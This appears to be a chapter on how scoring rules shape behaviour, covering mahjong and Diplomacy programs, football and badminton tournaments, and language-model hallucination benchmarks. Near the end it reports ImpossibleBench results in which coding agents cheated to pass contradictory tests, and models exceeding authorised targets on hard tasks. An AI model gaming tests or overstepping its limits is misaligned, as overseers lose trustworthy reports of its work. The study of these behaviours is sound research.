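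A game on Tenhou, the most popular website for Japanese Mahjong, lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and a player's rating depends only on the final order. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, describe a program that Microsoft developed to play there. They measure its strength by Tenhou's "stable rank", which in the room where it played is

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / fourth places − 2

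At a stable rank of 8, a player's gains and losses balance if first place earns 5, second earns 2, third earns nothing and fourth loses 10. Moving up from fourth to third is therefore worth 10, while moving from second to first is worth only 3.

Suppose a player enters the last round with 40,000 points, and the others have 25,000, 18,000 and 17,000. Trying to win the round gains 4,000 points 40% of the time, loses 12,000 to an opponent 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Playing safe loses 500 points on average, because an opponent sometimes wins with a drawn tile, but it keeps first place. (The numbers are invented.)

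| Choice | Average change in points | Chance of finishing first | Average placement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to win the round | +400 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Play safe | −500 | 100% | 5.0 |

An agent rewarded for points should try to win, whereas one rewarded for its placement should play safe. The two rewards also conflict when the agent is in last place. Li and colleagues show a last round in which Suphx was fourth and needed more than 12,000 points to move up. It could easily have won the round for less than that, but it would still have finished fourth.

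Part of the solution was a fixed rule that stops Suphx from declaring a winning hand in the last round if doing so would still leave it in last place.

### Rewarding a change in the forecast

Rewarding only the final placement, instead of points, gives every round of a game the same reward, whether the agent played it well or badly. The agent then needs many more games to learn which of its decisions helped.

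Li and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far. It learned from games between top human players on Tenhou, using information such as the score of each round, the running total and who was dealer. If Φ_k is the prediction after round k, the agent's reward for that round is

Φ_k − Φ_(k−1)

Suppose the network predicts a reward of 4.4 for the leader before the last round. The leader plays safe, loses 2,000 points and finishes first, which is worth 5. The reward for the round is 5 − 4.4 = +0.6, even though the leader lost points.

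Like the potential-based bonuses in the previous section, these rewards telescope over a whole game, adding up to the last prediction minus the first. If the last prediction equals the true reward for the final placement, the agent gets the same total as before, apart from a constant, but gets it earlier. Unlike potentials that a designer adds to an existing reward, which have to end at zero, Suphx's predictions replace the reward, so they have to end at its true value.

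The predictions do not account for how lucky the agent's starting tiles were. Li and colleagues point out that an easy win therefore earns as much as a difficult one, and they suggest correcting for this. The agent cannot influence the deal, so the luck adds noise to the reward without favouring the wrong move.

To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues trained one agent on round scores and another on changes in the prediction, for 1.5 million games each. Each agent then played a million games against three copies of a weaker program. The agent trained on changes in the prediction reached a higher stable rank, but Li and colleagues show the gain only in a chart and do not state its size. They also describe a last round in which both agents had a good hand and a big lead. The agent trained on round scores made a risky discard to try to win the round. The other discarded a tile that an opponent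 had just thrown away safely, and finished first.

The complete program also used other new training methods, so its results on Tenhou do not isolate the effect of the reward. The results still show that winning rounds is only loosely related to placing well.

| Player | First places | Fourth places | Rounds won | Rounds in which its discard gave an opponent the win | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
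| Bakuuchi (earlier program) | 28.0% | 22.4% | 23.07% | 12.16% | 6.59 |
| NAGA (earlier program) | 25.6% | 21.1% | 22.69% | 11.42% | 6.64 |
| Top human players | 28.0% | 20.5% | – | – | 7.46 |
| Suphx | 29.3% | 18.7% | 22.83% | 10.06% | 8.74 |

Suphx won slightly fewer rounds than Bakuuchi, but its stable rank was about two levels higher, mostly because it finished fourth less often.

An agent that takes risks to win a meaningless last round has learned what round scores reward, so more training on the same scores would not correct this behavior.

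### Diplomacy: sharing out an unfinished game

Mahjong always produces a final order, but in the board game Diplomacy most games stop before anyone has won, and the organiser has to decide what each player's position is worth. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright, but the others often join forces to stop a leader. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 games between people, about 60% of which were draws.

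*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes two scoring systems in use on the website webDiplomacy. Both give everything to an outright winner. In a draw, draw-size scoring gives every surviving player an equal share. Sum-of-squares scoring gives a player with C_i supply centres the share

C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Suppose four players survive. France has 12 centres, Turkey and Russia have 10 each, and Italy has 2. Turkey has time for one more campaign before the game ends in a draw. It can eliminate Italy by taking its last two centres, or it can take two from France. The table shows Turkey's share of the score under both systems, and under a third that divides the score in proportion to centres.

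| Turkey's campaign | Equal shares | In proportion to centres | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 29.4% | 28.7% |
| Eliminates Italy | 33.3% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Takes two centres from France | 25.0% | 35.3% | 41.4% |

When survivors share a draw equally, Turkey gains only by eliminating someone, so it should attack the weakest player. Sum-of-squares scoring makes attacking the leader more valuable. It divides each player's squared centre count by the sum of all players' squares. Taking a centre always raises the attacker's square. If a player with *a* centres takes one from a player with *b*, the sum changes by 2(*a* − *b* + 1), so it falls when the victim is at least two centres ahead.

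The scoring rule also changes the other players' interests. With equal shares, France and Russia also rise from 25% to 33.3% when Turkey eliminates Italy, so all three have a reason to cooperate against Italy. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Italy's elimination lowers France's share from 41.4% to 37.1% and Russia's from 28.7% to 25.8%, so both would rather see Italy survive.

Italy's incentive to help stop France from winning outright also depends on the scoring system. If France wins, Italy loses a 25% share of the score under equal shares but only 1.1% under sum-of-squares scoring, so a small player under the second system has little to lose by letting someone win.

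France itself should take more risks under equal shares than under sum-of-squares scoring. By the rule for risky play described at the start, France should try for an outright win under equal shares if its chance of winning is more than a third of its chance of losing. Under sum-of-squares scoring, its chance of winning has to be more than 0.71 times its chance of losing, because a draw is worth 41.4%.

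*Welfare Diplomacy* points out that both scoring systems are zero-sum because they divide a fixed total. With more than two players, though, a fixed total does not set every player against every other. France, Turkey and Russia can all gain if Italy's share shrinks.

### What Diplomacy programs were trained to maximise

DipNet was the first program to learn Diplomacy from a large collection of human games. It played a version without messages between players. Paquette and colleagues trained it to imitate people, then trained it further by self-play. The self-play reward was the average of two scores. The first gave +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each centre lost. The second gave 34 points for an outright win or, after a draw, a share of 34 points in proportion to the centres held.

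Because gains and losses cancel, a player cannot gain reward by repeatedly losing and retaking the same centre. But the first part also rewards a player for the centres it still holds when another player wins. Ignoring discounting, a player that grows from 3 centres to 12 gets a total reward of 10.5 if the game is a draw and 4.5 if another player wins. The second result would score zero under either of webDiplomacy's systems, so DipNet's reward gave it less incentive to stop an opponent from winning.

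DeepMind's agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) also received a share of the reward in proportion to their centres after a draw. A win scored 1 and a loss 0. After the first two years, each year of a training game had a 5% chance of ending in a forced draw.

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) chose sum-of-squares scoring. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict each player's final sum-of-squares score, and their program SearchBot used those predictions to choose moves. SearchBot scored 26.6% on average in 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, compared with 14.3% for an average player. However, the human host of each game chose the scoring system, so SearchBot sometimes tried to maximize its sum-of-squares score in games that were scored differently.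 The 26.6% average includes those games.

Researchers now usually use the same scoring. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) uses it, and *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model for the game, still uses it and also reports how often agents win outright, finish with the most centres, survive or are defeated.

A scoring system for draws also needs a rule for when the draw happens. If everyone knows which turn is the last, a player can betray an ally on that turn without fear of revenge. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament between people and the program Diplodocus in which games ended at random. From 1909 to 1912 in the game's calendar, each year began with a 20% chance that the game would stop, and from 1913 the chance was 40%. At these odds, about 41% of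 games would get past 1912. The players knew the odds, and Diplodocus had trained with them. The contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which also negotiates with people in writing. Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games, and its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The games stopped at the end of 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, according to the article's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). Cicero's networks receive the scoring system as an input, so in principle they can learn to play differently under each one.

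Some of the 40 games belonged to an eight-game tournament with yet another objective. Each participant could play up to six games, and their rank depended on the average of their best three. Over six games, a player who scored 25% in each and a player who scored 50% in three and nothing in the other three would both average 25%, but their tournament scores would be 25% and 50%. Cicero came first, although the tournament rewarded inconsistency and Cicero's planning maximised its expected score.

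There is little evidence of how the choice of scoring affected the way these programs played. Paquette, Gray and Bakhtin's teams compared training methods but not scoring systems. Paquette and colleagues found that self-play made DipNet worse at cooperation. After self-play, only 5.3% of the support it gave to other players' units made the difference between success and failure, down from 10.2%. They connect this with the known difficulty of learning to cooperate through simple reinforcement learning. The reward for capturing centres might have contributed, but they did not test a different reward.

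### Barbados against Grenada

All these programs had to learn from a reward what counted as doing well. Football players already know this, but that knowledge made no difference when Barbados and Grenada played a Caribbean Cup qualifying match on 27 January 1994.

According to Yates's *Losing to Win*, the organisers wanted to make the qualifying stage more exciting, so they ruled out draws. A level match went to extra time, where the first goal ended the match and counted as two. Only the top team in each group would qualify. Barbados had lost its first match 1–0 to Puerto Rico, and Grenada had beaten Puerto Rico 2–0, so Barbados needed to win by at least two goals.

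Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. A 2–1 win for Barbados would send Grenada through. After failing to score again, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal in the 87th minute to make it 2–2.

| Score after 90 minutes (Barbados first) | Extra time | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | None | Barbados |
| 2–1 | None | Grenada |
| 2–2 | Barbados scores, final score 4–2 | Barbados |
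| 2–2 | Grenada scores, final score 2–4 | Grenada |
| 3–2 or 2–3 | None | Grenada |

A team that averages 1.5 goals a match has about a 5% chance of scoring in any three minutes. If Barbados had a 90% chance of keeping the score at 2–2 for three minutes and a 50% chance of then winning extra time, the own goal gave it a 45% chance of qualifying. The own goal would have been the right choice even for a much weaker side.

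Grenada's players then realised that they would qualify with either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 loss, so they attacked both goals while Barbados defended both. The score stayed at 2–2 until extra time, when Barbados scored and qualified.

The double-value goal is also why Barbados needed to win by two. Grenada's 2–0 win over Puerto Rico came from a single goal in extra time. If that goal had counted once, a 2–1 win for Barbados would have left all three teams level on points and goal difference, and a further tiebreak would have decided the group.

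FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, and the organisers dropped the rule after the tournament. James Clarkson, Grenada's manager, said his players "did not even know which direction to attack" and complained that a team is meant to win by scoring in the other side's net, not its own.

Everyone on the pitch understood the purpose of the game when Barbados scored the own goal. OpenAI's boat-racing agent may have circled a lagoon for points because it had no way of knowing what a race is for, and two of OpenAI's suggested remedies were meant to supply that knowledge. The Barbados match shows that such knowledge is not enough if the prize still depends on the rule. A perfect maximiser of the chance of qualifying would also have scored the own goal, so the players were gaming the specification.

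### Three points for a win

The own goal was a response to an unusual rule in a single match. Football's change from two points for a win to three is better evidence about ordinary incentives, because it applied to whole leagues over many seasons.

The change did more than lower the relative value of a draw. The table shows how many points a team gains or loses when a goal changes the state of a match, assuming no further goals.

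| Goal | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| Team takes the lead | +1 | +2 |
| Team loses its lead to an equaliser | −1 | −2 |
| Team falls behind from level | −1 | −1 |
| Team equalises | +1 | +1 |

Scoring to take the lead became twice as valuable, as the reformers intended, but so did preventing an equaliser. A team one goal ahead can prevent one by defending, or by fouling opponents and breaking up play.

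Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied what teams did. A simple comparison of matches before and after the change would mix its effect with everything else that altered over the same years. They therefore also followed the same teams in a competition where the incentives had stayed the same. If fouls, for example, rose by two per match in the league and by half a foul in the other competition, this method would attribute the difference of one and a half to the new points. (These figures are only an illustration.)

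They found that teams put more effort into attack but also substantially more into what they call sabotage, meaning play that hinders the opponent, such as fouls. The two effects cancelled out, so the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead became more conservative, as one would expect from the table.

The method assumes that the change in the league did not affect the other competition. That may not be quite true, since a team with more to gain from league wins might rest its best players in its other matches.

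*The effect of incentives on sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons, 2010), a second study of the same change in Spanish football, points in the same direction. It tested the economist Edward Lazear's hypothesis that when rewards depend only on doing better than rivals, larger rewards lead people to damage their rivals' performance. The results were consistent with the hypothesis.

The reformers wanted more goals, but they gave the extra point for wins. Teams soon changed how they played in response. However, a team can win by scoring more or by stopping the other side from scoring, and the extra point was the same either way.

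### When losing helps a team qualify

A badly designed rule made conceding a goal worthwhile for Barbados, but tournaments with ordinary rules can also reward losing, because the result of one match affects who meets whom later. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four women's doubles pairs in badminton for trying to lose their last group matches. The pairs had already qualified for the next round, and losing was likely to give them an easier draw.

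Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, studies this format, in which the top two teams from each group advance. Suppose each group's winner then plays the other group's runner-up, and the strongest team in group B has finished second after a bad day. A team in group A that is already sure of a top-two place would have a 30% chance of beating that team and a 60% chance of beating the winner of group B. If it loses its last group match to finish second instead of first, it doubles its chance of reaching the next stage.

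Pauly proves that no tournament of this kind can rule out such situations while also meeting several reasonable conditions. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) explains that the result applies to two qualifying groups with no team in common.

Dagaev and Sonin proved a related theorem in 2018 for the case where the same teams compete in several tournaments at once, such as a national league and a cup. The prizes are places in another competition, and a team that earns two places can use only one. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a team to benefit from losing in some situation:

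- at least two of the tournaments are round-robins (everyone plays everyone) that award at least one place each;
- one round-robin and at least one knockout tournament award places, and a place that falls vacant does not always go to a team from the round-robin.

In an example of the second condition, the top two teams in a league enter the Champions League, and the winner of a cup enters the less prestigious Europa League. If the cup winner also finishes in the top two, the losing finalist takes its Europa League place. Team A beat team X in the cup final, and they meet again on the last day of the league season. A will finish second if it wins and third otherwise, while X is in mid-table.

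| Result of the league match | A enters | X enters |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | Champions League | Europa League |
| X wins | Europa League | Nothing |

X qualifies only by losing. According to *Misaligned incentives in sports*, the entry rules for the real Europa League had this kind of flaw until the 2014/15 season.

The theorems show that such situations can arise, not that teams exploit them. *A paradox of tournament seeding* acknowledges that, like earlier studies, it offers only hypothetical examples of teams that would do better by losing. A team that loses on purpose also has strong reason to hide it. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) cites a 2019 study by Fornwagner as probably the first evidence of a deliberate losing strategy.

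Disqualifying players, as the Olympic officials did, makes losing on purpose riskier but works only if somebody notices. Changing the allocation rule removes the reason to lose. If the vacant place in the example went to the third-placed team in the league, X would get nothing whether it won or lost.

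## Language models: declining to answer and giving up

Exam candidates who don't know an answer can guess or leave the question blank. A blank is a safe middle result, like a draw, and the examiner has to decide how many marks to give it. The people who train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, likewise have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer.

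### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 when

p > k/(1 + k)

The draw value formula gives the same number, k/(1 + k), for declining. The more declining is worth compared with a wrong answer, the more confident a model should be before it answers.

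| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Confidence needed | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| ⅓ | 25% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes declining worth as much as a draw in chess. A penalty of ⅓ makes a blind guess among four options average zero. With no penalty, declining is worth no more than a wrong answer, just as a draw in the sumo task was worth no more than a loss. Guessing then scores better on average than declining if the guess has any chance of being right.

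### Where invented answers come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper gives separate explanations for why models start to hallucinate and why later training does not stop them.

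The first explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with judging them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. The model can act as a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

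where δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements that the judge would accept and how often the training text contains them. If the judge does no better than chance, its error rate is ½. The model's own error rate must then be close to 1, provided the last two terms are small.

Birthdays fit this description because each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and no pattern distinguishes them. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts the training text very badly, so its δ is large.

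If the training text contained no errors, a model that matched it perfectly would make none either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect match would take an impossibly large amount of text. These early errors are therefore a learning failure by the standard of a perfect maximiser.

Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a useful assistant, should remove many of these errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't, because most tests of language models give no credit for declining to answer. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to answer the other 400 and scores 600, while the second guesses and scores about 680. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second would score only about 360.

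Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

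Under right-or-wrong marking, a perfect maximiser would guess whenever it was unsure. Better training on the same marking would therefore not remove the behaviour.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t). They suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (Their article gives the middle penalty as 2, but that would set the threshold at 67%.) Several human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

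Earlier hallucination tests often penalised errors without telling the model the size of the penalty. A developer then has to guess it, and a model that does best on one test may decline too often or too rarely to do best on another. If each question states the confidence threshold for answering, the same model can do best on every test by declining whenever its confidence is below that threshold. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, similarly received the scoring system as an input.

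Stated thresholds also let evaluators check whether a model can judge its own answers. If it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, and its confidence is accurate, at least 90% of those answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because a model that did well on one new test by declining to answer would still lose points on all the others.

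Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when models can search the web, because searches sometimes fail. They are replying to the objection that models with web search seldom need to guess. Searching also does not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Another limitation is that real answers do not divide neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". A biography can contain one small mistake or twenty serious ones, and a careful writer can leave out a doubtful detail and still write the rest. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but defend their scheme as a practical improvement on marking that recognises only right and wrong. They are less keen on having models state their confidence in every answer, because people do not normally say they are 1/365 certain of a birthday.

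The proof applies to models that fit their training text well, and it does not rule out a model that declines to answer. No model can answer every question correctly, because some facts are missing from its training and some problems are too hard to compute. Some readers took the research to mean that models will always hallucinate. A guide on Illinois Tech's library website cites it and calls hallucinations inevitable, though it says they may become rarer.

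The link between benchmarks and training is the least certain part of the argument. Benchmarks mostly measure finished models, so they encourage guessing only if developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or train with rewards that work the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) claims more directly that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This is plausible, but the research supports it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, not a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules.

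### A test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. Models answer 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering from memory, without searching. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and a partly right answer or a refusal 0. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, 25 is partly right and 28 is wrong. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

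The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, which is vaguer than a stated threshold. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it takes "confident" to mean 90% sure, it will decline many questions when answering would have raised its score.

A model that declined every question would score 0. When the test came out in November 2025, that would have put it fourth of 36 models, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. Refusing to serve in Tennis scored well for much the same reason. By November 2026 the best score was 54, even though a new version in October had removed questions that had become too easy.

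Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions the model got wrong, got partly right or declined. The table shows recent rates for five leading models, all published by Artificial Analysis. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the Claude figure from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the Gemini figures from the results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

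| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A model with a high hallucination rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the second-highest share of right answers of any model. The results page also gives overall scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. The score is 100 × (A − h(1 − A)), where A is the share of right answers and h is the hallucination rate, so the shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the score and the rate.

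| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude got more questions right, but Gemini scored higher because it made far fewer errors. If wrong answers carried no penalty and both models answered as they did here, Claude would win by 65 to 59. Gemini scores higher once the penalty is more than about half a point.

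The test is one of nine in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, so declining to answer now affects a model's overall rank, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the index to fewer hallucinations.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate can penalise good decisions. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. It should answer them all, because on average it would get 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net gain of 20 points. But its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would have given a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. Declining all 100 would cut the rate to 0% but lose the 20 points.

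A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. According to Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, before Google's Gemini 4 models were added to the list.

Hallucination rates from different tests can differ widely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and later changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. A test will produce a lower rate if its questions are easier, or if it divides errors by all answers instead of only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

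These rates don't directly show what a model's training rewarded. One would expect a high rate if training never penalised wrong answers. But a model may also guess because it overestimates its chances of being right, which would be a learning failure, or because it takes "confident" to mean only fairly sure.

The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise cannot be the whole explanation either. The leading developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%. Developers have evidently found ways to reduce guessing while those benchmarks remain in use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (Both figures come from the earlier version of the test, so they are not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2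 Astra.)

Asking a model the same questions with several penalties for mistakes would be more informative. If it declined more often as the penalty rose, it could evidently identify its doubtful answers, and its guesses at a low penalty would be a response to the scoring. If it guessed just as often when the penalty was nine points, it would either be bad at judging its answers or not be following the instructions.

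### Tasks that an agent cannot honestly complete

Language models increasingly work as agents on long tasks, such as repairing software. An agent also needs a way to give up, equivalent to leaving an answer blank, in case the task turns out to be impossible.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written description. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating. An agent's cheating rate was the share of tasks it passed. This rate counts only successful cheating, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed scores the same as an honest one.

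The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But stopping did not end the task, and the agents kept receiving reports that their work had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task immediately by submitting a set phrase to ask for human help. On one set of tasks, this option reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, and that of its o3 model from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on 50% of the tasks without it.

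Asking for help did not count as passing the tests, so a perfect maximiser of tests passed would have ignored this new option and kept cheating. The OpenAI models mostly stopped cheating, so they were not simply trying to pass as many tests as possible. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they had an accepted way to stop.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated. On a different set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when instructed to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop at flawed tests and not force a pass. The same strict wording lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

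Letting agents submit several times had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, it raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

An agent with an exit may give up on a task it could have finished, just as a Go program may resign a game it could have won. Zhong and colleagues found that performance on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly, but even a small drop can matter if impossible tasks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and an exit lowers the cheating rate on those from 54% to 9%, which prevents about 22 cases of cheating. If the exit also makes the agent abandon 3% of the other 950 tasks when it would have solved them, it loses about 28 honest solutions. (The 50 tasks and the 3% are invented.) The exit is still worthwhile if an undetected cheat does more harm than an unfinished task.

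A developer who wanted to train agents to give up and ask for help would have to choose a reward for doing so. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and asking for help earns r. To maximize its expected reward, an honest agent should ask whenever its chance of success is below r. It never gains by asking if r is 0, but if r is 0.3, it should give up on every task where its chance is below 30%, including many that are difficult but possible.

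Cheating makes it harder to choose r, the reward for asking for help. If cheating would pass the tests half the time, r has to be above 0.5 for asking to be the better choice, but then the agent should also give up on any task it has less than a 50% chance of completing honestly. Rewarding only requests that turn out to be justified would avoid this, but somebody has to check them.

By September 2026, OpenAI was testing a related behaviour, which was whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and that the GPT-6 Astra model never did. This is a large improvement in staying within limits, but it doesn't show that the model reports when a task is impossible. An agent could also stay within its limits by trying until its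 time ran out, or by falsely reporting success.

### Chess games lost to invalid replies

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess test in which a language model cannot resign. On each turn, the model can view the board, get a list of legal moves or make a move. It loses if it fails to give a valid reply three times in a row or uses up ten exchanges without moving. The game is a draw once each side has made 100 moves.

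Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The table shows five of the models. Their scores, calculated from the published shares of wins, draws and losses, count a draw as half a win, as in chess.

| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by invalid replies or failing to move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
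| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90% | 6.7% | 0% | 48% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 10% | 53.3% | 0% | 36.7% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60% | 32% |

Qwen2.5-Max never won a game, even against random moves. Its games averaged 197 turns, counting both players' turns, and the limit was 200, so nearly all its draws must have come from reaching the limit. DeepSeek-R1 won seven and drew five of the 12 games in which it followed the rules for replying. It still scored much lower than Qwen2.5-Max, because it lost 18 games for breaking those rules, regardless of the position on the board.

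Which of these two models ranks higher also depends on how much a draw is worth. DeepSeek-R1 would have come out ahead if a draw were worth less than about 0.29 of a win. Under football scoring, where a draw is worth ⅓ of a win, Qwen2.5-Max would still be slightly ahead.

The move limit may particularly disadvantage models that win slowly. Kolasani and colleagues give a model no record of earlier moves, so it presumably cannot tell how many moves remain or whether it is repeating a position. Pardo and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty when they could not see the time left.

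Changing how a model enters its moves can greatly change its score. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% under the usual setup. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7% against the same opponent. xAI's Grok 3 Mini rose only from 61.7% to 71.7%, which could be chance over 30 games.

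Kolasani and colleagues set out to measure instruction-following as well as chess skill, and they report the causes of losses separately. They use games against a random opponent partly to find models that can reliably finish a game, and then play some of those models against a chess engine. A model that cannot return a valid move would be little use as an agent, however well it evaluated the position. But someone who saw only the overall scores could easily conclude that Qwen2.5-Max was the better chess player.

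Technical failures also count differently in the two stages. Kolasani and colleagues exclude games that ended because a model took too long to respond when the opponent was random, but include them when the opponent was the engine, to reflect real use. They noticed that OpenAI's models timed out more often when set to reason for longer, so a setting that improves a model's moves can also make it lose games.
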